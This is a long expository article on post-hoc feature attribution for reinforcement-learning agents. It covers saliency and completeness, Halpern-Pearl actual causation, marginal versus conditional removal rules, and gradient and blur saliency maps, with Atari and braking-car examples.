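# Finding the input features that cause a reinforcement-learning agent's decisions: saliency and completeness in post-hoc explanation

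## Policies, observations and explanations made after training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each available action. Such networks play video games, steer simulated cars and recommend treatments for sepsis, but people can't tell from the weights why a network favored one action over another. Attribution methods partly explain an action by scoring how much each part of the observation contributed to it. Post-hoc attribution methods do this after training, without changing the policy's weights or structure.

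People who test or deploy agents have practical reasons to want to know which input features cause an agent's decisions. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite trust, compliance and debugging as reasons, especially in healthcare, driving and finance. A policy may score well in testing while relying on something that will be missing or different in use, and the score alone will not reveal this. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should let it control a nuclear fusion reactor.

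*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 32 explain actions with saliency maps, which are pictures of the scores that a method gives to the parts of an observation. Most of the saliency experiments used Atari games. Of the 238 papers that fall squarely within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method.

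### An agent playing Breakout

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and the next observation. In Breakout, an Atari 2600 game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the documentation for the standard software that runs these games, lists four actions (do nothing, serve the ball, move right, move left), five lives, and points for each brick based on its colour. The observation is the screen, 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each.

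Training pushes the agent towards a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps cuts the weight of a point to about 0.37.

Two further quantities measure how good a situation is under a policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from situation $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not $\pi$ favours it, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Weighting the action values by the policy's own probabilities gives back the state value:

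$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose the ball is falling towards the left edge and the paddle is in the middle. Moving left then has a much higher action value than moving right, which would lose a life. While the ball is still rising towards the bricks, the two values are nearly equal because the paddle has time to recover from either move.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first deep network to learn control policies directly from screen images. This deep Q-network estimates a value for each action, and the agent plays the action with the highest value. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used another common kind of agent, whose network directly outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the state value $V$. An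 attribution method can therefore target a probability, an action value or a state value, and the scores for the same screen may differ depending on the target.

A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so it lacks information the agent needs (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*). The console's 128 bytes of memory hold the full state of the game, but the agent receives only the picture. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the last four frames into one observation. They turned each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and fed the network an array of 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. Four positions of the ball are enough to work out its direction and speed. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game among 49 standard Atari games that stayed partly hidden with four frames. *Pixel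 to policy* (2023) reports that a Breakout agent trained without stacking was poor at sensing the ball's direction. Papers in this field often call the stacked input the state, though strictly it is an observation.

Stacking matters for explanation because the ball appears in the observation as four separate patches of pixels, and a method can score each patch differently. Shi and colleagues measured how much the frames contribute by masking part of the content of chosen frames without changing the agent. Masking any one of the three older frames reduced the agent's performance only slightly. Masking the newest frame reduced it more, and when the newest three were masked together, performance nearly collapsed.

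Hausknecht and Stone's alternative was a recurrent network, which takes in one frame at a time and carries a memory forward. Part of what causes such an agent's actions is in that memory, and saliency scores for the current frame cannot show that part.

### Features and post-hoc explanation

A feature is any part of the observation that a method scores. It can be a pixel, an object such as the paddle, a square on a game board, or a named variable such as a vehicle's speed. The choice of features affects the explanation. Saulières reproduces two maps for a moment in Ms. Pac-Man when the agent moved right, one over pixels and one over whole objects. The object map gives high scores to Ms. Pac-Man and to the pills on the right-hand path, and none to the icon for a remaining life. This map is easy to read only because someone had already defined the objects.

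An explanation is post-hoc when it takes the trained policy as given. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, write of a "pretrained and static policy". *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies two tests of how far a neural-network policy for sepsis treatment depends on an input variable. Permutation shuffles the variable's values across observations and measures how much the choice of action changes, leaving the network intact. Pruning edits the network by setting to zero every weight that leads out of the variable's input neuron. The pruning result still describes the policy as trained, because the edited first layer computes exactly what the original layer would compute if that input were zero.

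### Agents built to show their attention

The alternative is to build the explanation into the agent before training. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, did this by forcing all visual information through a bottleneck. A vision network with a memory turns each Atari frame into a 27-by-20 grid whose cells each hold two lists of numbers, a key and a value. A second recurrent network, which chooses actions, computes four queries from its own state at the previous step. For each query, the agent takes the inner product with every cell's key and rescales the results into positive weights that sum to one over the grid. These weights form the attention map. The action-choosing network receives the weighted sum of the cells' values and gets no other view of the screen.

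The bottleneck did not hurt play overall. With a human player's score set at 100%, the attention agent reached a median of 407.1% across the Atari games, against 284.5% for an ordinary feedforward agent. Which agent did better, and by how much, varied widely by game. In Seaquest the attention agent scored 546.5% and the feedforward agent 8.5%, but in Chopper Command the attention agent scored 12.3% and the feedforward agent 5,885.2%. In Breakout the attention agent did somewhat worse, at 2,284.2% against 2,963.5%. Its maps for that game showed a pattern that Mott and colleagues call a trip wire. Attention first spread around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path, and the paddle moved when the ball crossed that point.

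They also checked the maps by intervention. When they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, performance did not drop on four games, including Breakout. In Seaquest, they pasted a fish into the image at a time and place where none had appeared in training, and the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired.

These checks support only part of what a reader might conclude from a bright patch on the map. A weight near zero means that almost nothing from that cell reaches the action-choosing network at that step. A high weight means that the cell's contents reach the network, but later layers may not use them. The cells are also not pixels, because the vision network has already blended each one with its surroundings and with earlier frames. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

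Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained masks together with the policy. A mask is an array of numbers from 0 to 1 that multiplies the observation, or an encoding of it, to keep some parts and suppress others. Their agents earn several kinds of reward. In Gopher, a game about guarding carrots, hitting the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15. Each kind of reward has its own mask, which should keep enough information to predict that reward, keep little else, and share little information with the other masks.

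The R-Mask version trains the masks by predicting rewards. The action chosen from the masked input matched the action chosen from the full input about 85% of the time in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so in the harder game the masks changed about a third of the decisions they were meant to explain. The other version, Q-Mask, removes this mismatch by having the agent act on the masked input, but this can lower the score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score was 29.9 without the training terms that favour small, separate masks and 19.8 with them, although the terms made no clear difference in Gopher. The approach also needs a task whose reward comes in several distinguishable parts.

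Both designs require researchers to change the agent and retrain it. Shi et al. and Yang et al. object to attention-based agents because the method cannot explain a policy that already exists, or one whose structure nobody may alter. A retrained agent is also a different agent, as the Chopper Command scores show, so its attention map is not evidence about the policy it replaced.

Post-hoc methods explain the policy that somebody actually intends to use, but they give weaker grounds for believing the explanation than methods that build interpretability into the policy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc attribution can succeed for language models, but nothing guarantees that it will, because standard training does not tie any human-readable variables to the prediction. Lu and colleagues add that saliency maps do not use any record of the agent's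 rewards or of how its situation changed. That criticism applies more to maps computed from a single moment than to some other post-hoc methods. Shi and colleagues, for instance, fitted their explanations to 10,000 episodes of the agent's own play. Building in interpretability remains attractive for an agent that does not exist yet, and *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (2026) does so by placing meaningful intermediate variables inside a robot's policy.

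### One decision or the whole policy

A saliency map is a local explanation because it concerns one action in one situation, whereas a global explanation describes the policy's behaviour as a whole. Strategy summaries are one global method. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes them as demonstrations of the agent's behaviour in carefully selected situations. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the selection can favour situations that the agent meets unusually often or rarely, or those whose state value is higher or lower than that of their neighbours. A strategy summary shows what the agent does, but not which features caused it to do so.

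Researchers have tried adding saliency maps to policy summaries, which show an agent's behavior in selected situations. The results were weak, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* replaced the maps with a breakdown of the expected reward into its parts.

Feature scores can also be made global by pooling over many observations, as when permutation gives one score per patient variable. However, pooling hides how a feature's importance varies between situations. In Breakout, the ball's position may decide the action while the ball is falling and hardly affect it while the ball is rising. An average over the whole game would rate the ball as moderately important, which is wrong in both situations. Similarly, a single saliency map that highlights the ball does not establish that the agent tracks the ball in general.

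### Two ways to be wrong

An explanation can highlight features that do not matter, and it can leave out features that do. Shi and colleagues reported both errors in the saliency maps of three earlier methods on Ms. Pac-Man and the racing game Enduro, though they judged this by eye from regions they had circled. In Breakout, a map makes the first error if it highlights the life counter when changing the counter would not change the action. It makes the second if it highlights only the paddle when moving the ball would change the action. It is easy to avoid either error if the other is allowed. A map that highlights the entire screen omits nothing, and a map that highlights only a few pixels of the ball may include nothing irrelevant but still miss most of what drove the decision.

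Both errors are judged against the policy, not the game. Researchers do not always keep to this standard, as their treatment of the score display on Atari screens shows. Lu and colleagues class the display as non-causal, and when a map of action values in Gopher highlighted it, they called the result a causal fallacy. But when Mott and colleagues blurred small regions of a Ms. Pac-Man screen one at a time, they found that their ordinary agent's estimate of $V$ responded mostly to the score. If a network does use the display in this way, a map that highlights it is correct, even if the dependence looks odd to a person, and may show a tester exactly what they needed to find.

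The two demands are usually called saliency and completeness, but neither term has a settled meaning. As a criterion, saliency requires that the highlighted features drive the decision, and that more strongly highlighted features drive it more. Completeness can mean that the explanation omits no feature that drives the decision (coverage completeness), or that the feature scores sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none (additive completeness). An explanation can satisfy either kind of completeness without satisfying the other.

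## What it means for a feature to cause an action, and to be absent

A feature causes a decision if changing the feature would change the decision. Testing this requires an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a system by a set of equations, one for each variable that the system determines. Intervening on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the equations again then gives the effects of the intervention.

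Intervening is different from observing. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Such patients do badly under any treatment, so the records link aggressive treatment with poor outcomes even if the treatment helps. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, $P(Y \mid X = x)$ describes the outcomes of patients who received treatment $x$. Only $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x))$, which describes the outcomes if somebody gave $x$ regardless of the doctor's hunch, isolates the effect of the treatment.

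A policy is easy to experiment on, because anyone who can run the network can copy an observation, change some of its numbers and run the network again. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the features of a real object from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the things they describe. For example, a red light makes the car ahead stop, but an experimenter can change the number for either one in the input array without changing the other. Editing the array is therefore a different experiment from changing the road or the game, where several features would change together.

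Causal claims can be general ("smoking causes lung cancer") or concern a particular event, in which case philosophers speak of actual causation. *Null importance* (2026) defines a general kind of causal relevance for a feature $X_j$ as the largest difference that any two of its values can make to the output:

$$R_j = \sup_{x,\,x'} D\big(P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = x)),\; P(Y \mid \text{do}(X_j = x'))\big)$$

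Here $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If $R_j$ is zero, no intervention on the feature alone changes the distribution of outputs. A feature with a large $R_j$ may still have made no difference to a particular action, so explaining that action requires a definition of actual cause.

### A car that brakes for two reasons

Suppose a simulated car's policy has three features, each equal to 1 or 0. $L$ is 1 if the traffic light is red, $C$ is 1 if the car ahead has stopped, and $W$ is 1 if the road is wet. The car brakes if $L = 1$ or $C = 1$, and the policy does not use $W$. All three features are now 1, so the car brakes. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

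| Features removed | Input (L, C, W) | Does the car brake? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| L | 0, 1, 1 | Yes |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | Yes |
| W | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| L and W | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| C and W | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| L and C | 0, 0, 1 | No |
| L, C and W | 0, 0, 0 | No |

The oldest test, which comes from the law, counts an event A as a but-for cause of B if B would not have happened without A. A single feature passes this test if changing only its value could have changed the action. Neither the red light nor the stopped car is a but-for cause of the braking, because either alone is enough to make the agent brake. The wet road is not one either. A method that removes one feature at a time would therefore find no cause of the braking.

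Another test is whether a set of features is sufficient, meaning that the output stays the same when only those features are kept. $\{L\}$ is sufficient because the car still brakes when $C$ and $W$ are both 0, and $\{C\}$ is sufficient because it also brakes when $L$ and $W$ are both 0. Any larger set that includes $L$ or $C$ is also sufficient, but $\{W\}$ is not.

Features are jointly necessary if removing all of them changes the output and removing only some of them does not. In this example, $L$ and $C$ are jointly necessary. Removing all three features also stops the braking, but $W$ contributes nothing to the change.

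The answers would be different for a car that brakes only when the light is red and the car ahead has stopped. Removing either feature would prevent the braking, so each would be a but-for cause, and neither would be sufficient alone. Both cars use the same two features, so a saliency map that only highlights $L$ and $C$ cannot show which rule the car follows.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 for cases where the but-for test fails. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, yet most people would say it broke the bottle.

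On Halpern and Pearl's definition, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

- $X = x$ and the event both occur.
- Under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, changing $X$ would prevent the event.
- No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The last condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Halpern points out that without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could count as a cause of a fire that the cigarette alone started. The central idea, as summarized in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), is that A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B given some appropriate further fact. The three published versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015, differ in which further facts count as appropriate.

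The 2001 and 2005 versions allow contingencies that did not occur, provided that the event would still happen under the contingency if $X$ kept its actual value. Under the contingency $C = 0$, the car brakes if $L = 1$ and drives on if $L = 0$, so the red light is a cause. The stopped car is a cause by the same argument. The wet road is not a cause, because $W$ makes no difference under any setting of $L$ and $C$.

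The 2005 version is stricter, because the event must also still happen when only part of the contingency applies. For example, another car brakes if the car ahead has stopped, or if a pedestrian is both nearby and walking towards the road. In this case, the car ahead has stopped and a pedestrian is standing still nearby. The 2001 version counts the pedestrian's nearness as a cause of the braking, because it would matter if the pedestrian were walking and the road ahead were clear. The 2005 version does not, because the car would not brake if the road ahead were clear and the pedestrian were standing still.

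Halpern's 2015 version allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. In the first braking example, $C$ must stay at 1, so changing $L$ alone does not change the action. The only cause is the pair $\{L, C\}$, and each feature is only part of a cause. Halpern obtains the same result for a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started.

When the only variables are a policy's inputs and its output, holding the other inputs at their actual values adds nothing to the but-for test, because changing one input leaves the others as they were anyway. The 2015 definition then picks out exactly the jointly necessary sets. It gives different answers once the description includes intermediate steps, such as whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit, and if that stays fixed while Suzy refrains from throwing, the bottle survives, so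 Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern also shows that the lightning and the match become full causes of the forest fire when the description includes variables for how it started (by lightning alone, by the match alone or by both). Treating a network's hidden units as variables could likewise change which inputs count as causes. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and judges definitions by their usefulness.

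Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to policies in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*. The event to explain is the policy's choice of action $a$ in state $s$. In one of their causal models, the possible causes are the features of the state, and the rewards and the rules of the environment are background conditions. In another, the possible causes are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of future states. Choosing which factors to treat as possible causes is like leaving oxygen out of an explanation of a house fire, because oxygen was necessary for the fire but isn't what people asking about it want to know.

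Nashed and colleagues mainly use the 2005 version. They call a set that meets every condition except minimality a weak cause, and a minimal weak cause an actual cause. They also call definitions of this type "but-for" definitions, a looser use of the term than Halpern's. Each cause gets a responsibility of $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables in the contingency that reveals its effect. The red light has a responsibility of 1/2 because its effect appears only when $C$ is set to 0. If the car ahead had been moving, its responsibility would have been 1.

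On this account the braking has two causes with one feature each, but under Halpern's 2015 version it has one cause with two features. Nashed and colleagues support the 2001 and 2005 versions in their software, but not the 2015 one. They note that the choice of definition changes both what counts as a cause and the scores. A claim to have found "the causal features" of an action is therefore incomplete without the definition used.

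*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues that the but-for test is inadequate for decisions that unfold over time, because changing an early action also changes the conditions under which agents take later ones. If the light had been green a minute ago, the car might now be on another street with no stopped car in front of it. Attribution methods avoid this problem by holding the rest of a single observation fixed, so their results describe only what the network computes from that observation, not what would have happened on the road.

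### Causes as aids to prediction

Causes can also be defined through prediction. In 1969, the economist Clive Granger proposed that one time series causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the available information provides. This can be tested from recorded data, without intervention. For a policy, a feature is a Granger cause of the action if a predictor of the action makes smaller errors with the feature than without it. Some methods train masks on a version of this criterion.

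A feature can be one kind of cause without being the other. If cars stop more often in the rain, the wet road $W$ helps to predict braking when the predictor lacks the light $L$ and the car ahead $C$, although the policy does not use $W$. The wet road adds nothing once the predictor has $L$ and $C$, so whether $W$ counts as a Granger cause depends on the predictor's other inputs. A Granger test can also miss features that the policy does use. If the light were red exactly when the car ahead had stopped, neither feature would improve a prediction that already used the other, and a test that dropped one feature at a time would find that neither was a Granger cause.

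Prediction error is usually averaged over many moments. $L$ may improve predictions across a whole drive because the car sometimes meets a red light on an empty road, yet make no difference at the moment in question. *Null importance* therefore distinguishes causal relevance from predictive usefulness. A feature score based on prediction cannot support a claim about interventions without further evidence.

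### What takes the place of a missing feature

In the braking example, setting a feature to 0 removed it, because 0 meant that the light was not red or that the car ahead had not stopped. Most features have no value that means "absent". A neural network requires a number at every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another one. The removal rule is the procedure that chooses the replacement.

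The simplest rule is to replace a removed feature with a fixed placeholder, such as zero or a black patch. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the placeholder is usually a meaningful input value for the policy. Suppose the car measures the gap to the car ahead in metres, and brakes if the light is red or the gap is under 10. The light is red and the gap is 5. Setting the gap to 0 puts the car ahead against the front bumper instead of removing it. The car then brakes even with both the light and the gap "removed", so the empty set becomes sufficient and no features are jointly necessary. A placeholder of 100 metres restores the earlier verdicts, although the policy is the same. Beechey and colleagues object more generally that an agent has no reason to treat a special value as a sign of missing information unless it was trained to.

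Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This removes fine detail without adding a hard-edged black shape, and keeps the colours close to the original. But it removes some features more thoroughly than others. A blurred ball in Breakout becomes a faint smear in the same place, and the network may still be able to locate it. In the middle of a large area of one colour, blurring changes nothing, so the area would score zero even if the policy relied on it. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature is unimportant or that the blur failed to hide it.

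One could also train a new policy that never receives the missing feature. Beechey and colleagues reject this for post-hoc explanation because the new policy solves a different problem and may not act as the original agent would. They add that training with hidden features may never settle on a policy.

### Marginal and conditional averaging

A less arbitrary approach is to try many replacement values and average the outputs. Let $T$ be the set of features to keep, with actual values $x_T$, and let $X_{\bar T}$ stand for the others. The marginal rule draws the other features from their overall distribution, ignoring the values of the kept ones:

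$$f_T^{\text{marg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\big]$$

In practice, this means pasting the kept features into other recorded observations, running the policy on each and averaging the results. The conditional rule uses only replacements that fit the kept features:

$$f_T^{\text{cond}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar T}) \mid X_T = x_T\big]$$

Suppose that the braking car brakes at 50% of all recorded moments, and at 70% of the moments when the road is wet, because traffic is heavier in the rain. The rules then give these probabilities of braking:

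| Features kept | Placeholder of 0 | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C and W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules make the red light sufficient. Under the conditional rule alone, keeping the wet road raises the probability of braking from 0.5 to 0.7. The policy does not use $W$, but $W$ carries information about the features the policy does use.

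Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, where the two inputs are always equal and each is 1 half the time. Suppose both are 1. With neither input kept, the average output is 1/2 under either rule. If only $X_2$ is kept, the marginal rule still gives 1/2, because it draws $X_1$ independently of $X_2$. The conditional rule gives 1, because $X_2 = 1$ guarantees that $X_1 = 1$. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. Under the conditional rule, they are 1/4 for each input. Under the marginal rule, they are 1/2 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

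Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional rule is wrong for this purpose, because it gives a score to an input that the function never reads. Their argument goes back to the difference between intervening and observing. If somebody sets the inputs in $T$ by hand, this reveals nothing about the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \text{do}(X_T = x_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\big]$$

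The right-hand side is the marginal rule, which breaks the link between kept and removed features but preserves the links among the removed ones. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, proposed the conditional rule in theory and used the marginal rule as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is itself the correct calculation.

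They also compared the rules on linear functions, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Some tests used simulated data with three or ten features. Others used smartphone measurements of human activity, with 1,000 runs that each fitted a linear model to predict one randomly chosen measurement from three others. The marginal rule came closer to the true contributions, but for a linear function it yields exactly the quantity they had chosen as the truth. The tests therefore measure how far the conditional rule departs from that standard, without showing that the standard is right.

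Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule, though their framework allows others. For a policy $\pi$ and a set of known features, they take the average probability of action $a$ over the states that the agent visits and that match those features:

$$\mu(s_T, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S, a) \mid S_T = s_T\big]$$

They prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, this one has the smallest average squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. It is therefore the best guess that an observer who sees only part of the state can make about what the agent will do. If the goal is to learn what information a feature carries about the agent's action, a positive score for $X_2$ is correct.

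The two rules therefore disagree largely because they answer different questions. Compare $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$ with $g(X_1, X_2) = X_2$. Since the inputs are always equal in the data, both functions give the same outputs there, and the conditional rule gives them the same explanation. The marginal rule assigns all the credit to $X_1$ for $f$ and to $X_2$ for $g$. A tester who wants to know what will happen if a sensor fails, or if two features stop moving together, needs to distinguish the two functions. The conditional rule is therefore a poor basis for calling a feature causal, if that means that intervening on the feature changes the output.

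The conditional rule can also mislead on an Atari screen. A good Breakout agent keeps its paddle near where the ball will land, so the paddle's position carries information about the ball. If the rule keeps only the paddle, it may still predict the action fairly well, even for a network that responds mostly to the ball. The rule can then credit the paddle with some of the ball's influence, and this error can grow as the agent plays better.

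The conditional rule is also much harder to compute. The marginal rule needs only a store of past observations, but the conditional rule needs the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones. With thousands of pixels, there may be no other recorded frame whose kept pixels match exactly, so researchers have to estimate this distribution with another model. An error in that model becomes an error in the explanation.

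### Inputs unlike any in training

The marginal rule also has a serious weakness, which is that it can create off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike any that occurred in the policy's training. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, when the rule keeps $X_1 = 1$, it evaluates the function at $(1, 0)$ half the time, although the two inputs never differ in the data. In Breakout, pasting the paddle from one frame into another can produce a screen with two paddles, or a ball that jumps across the screen between the stacked frames.

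This does no harm for the simple function $f$, because its formula fixes the output everywhere. But training a neural network adjusts its outputs on the observations the agent encounters, and only indirectly affects its outputs on others. If the agent moves right when a black square covers the ball, the cause may be the missing ball or an odd response to black squares, and we can't tell which from the change in action alone. The edit is still an intervention, and it shows how the network responds to the altered screen, but that response may not be the effect of the ball's absence.

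The conditional rule avoids this problem if its estimates are good, because it evaluates the policy only on observations that could really occur. Unlike the other averaging rule, however, it cannot determine which of two features the network uses when they always move together, because no realistic observation changes one without the other.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* formalises the concern by calling an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the intervention's actual effect within a stated tolerance. Validity requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model was trained on or explicitly regularised for. Zeros, random words and arbitrary masks usually fail the test of validity. Guide Labs, the company behind the work, trained its language model to reconstruct text in which a mask symbol had replaced some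 of the words. The model therefore learned to treat the symbol as meaning that no information is available at that position, so the symbol can be used to remove words later.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, apply a similar idea to image classifiers. One network produces a mask, and a second classifies both the full image and the masked one. They avoid blacking out the hidden regions because this would shift the images too far from ordinary ones. They fill the gaps with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image:

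$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $N$ is the noise, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks, although the masks hid much of each image. Matching the mean and standard deviation does not make noise look like a natural image, so the method requires training on the masked images.

That training also limits what the masks can show about other networks. Formby and colleagues reward the classifier for giving the right answer from the visible part of the image and for representing the masked image much as it represents the full one, so the visible part is sufficient partly because of this training. A classifier trained only on full images might have needed more of the image, or a different part of it.

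Very few of the agents that people want to explain have had such training. For an ordinary Atari agent, black patches, blurred regions and most of the composite screens that the marginal rule creates fail the validity condition. Someone explaining such an agent can still repeat the test under several removal rules. A result that holds under all of them, like the sufficiency of the red light, is less likely to be an artefact of the replacement values than one that appears under a single rule, like the credit for the wet road.

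## Saliency as the effect of changing one feature

The most direct way to score a feature is to change it, leave the rest of the observation alone, and measure how far the policy's output moves. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, describing each by how it removes features, which output it examines, and how it summarises the results. Three methods designed for reinforcement-learning agents (blur saliency, object saliency and SARFA) summarise results in the same way, because each removes one feature at a time, but they differ in how they remove it and which outputs they compare. Gradient saliency, an older method, changes a feature slightly instead of removing it.

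All four aim to meet the saliency criterion, but none tests for coverage completeness, so a map may leave out a feature that matters.

### Gradients

Near any particular observation, a neural network behaves almost like a linear function. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this approximation for the value of the chosen action:

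$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the actual screen, and $w$ holds the rate at which $Q$ changes when each pixel changes very slightly on its own. A gradient saliency map is a picture of these rates. For a network with several outputs, the rates form a matrix called the Jacobian, so the method is also called Jacobian saliency. Cheng and colleagues trace its use on deep reinforcement-learning agents to work from 2016 that differentiated the network's outputs with respect to the stacked input frames.

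Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass through the network gives the rates for every pixel. But a rate describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a car brakes fully whenever the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres, and the gap is now 5. The car would brake just as hard at 5.1 metres, so the gradient is zero, although setting the gap to 100 metres would release the brakes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list sensitivity among the standard requirements for attribution methods, meaning that a feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero score. The gradient fails this requirement here because it gives the gap a score of zero.

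Gradients can also change abruptly. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network unit whose output stays at zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises steadily. The gradient is 0 just below 10 and 1 just above it, so two nearly identical observations can produce different maps. SmoothGrad reduces these jumps by averaging the gradients over several copies of the observation with random noise added. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 copies. The braking car would still score zero, however, unless the noise were large enough to move some copies past the 10-metre threshold.

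Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning. The change that raises an output fastest is usually a combination of tiny adjustments to many pixels, which would never appear in a game. They found gradient-based saliency maps generally poor and proposed blurring parts of the image instead.

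### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues studied actor-critic agents, whose network outputs both a policy and an estimate of the state value $V$. Their method blurs a small area around one pixel of the current frame $I$:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I) \odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask $M(i,j)$ is largest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades smoothly with distance, so the result is blurred near that pixel and sharp elsewhere.

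The network then runs on the altered frame. The score for the policy is half the squared change in its logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities in its last step. The score for the value estimate has the same form:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u(I) - u(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

Here $u$ is the list of logits and $I'$ is the altered frame. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and stretched the resulting grid to the size of the screen. Their frames measured 80 by 80 pixels, so each map took about 256 runs of the network.

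Blur saliency is related to the gradient because, for a small change, the difference in logits is approximately the gradient in the direction of that change, multiplied by its size. The method therefore measures sensitivity in only one chosen direction, towards a locally blurred screen. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret.

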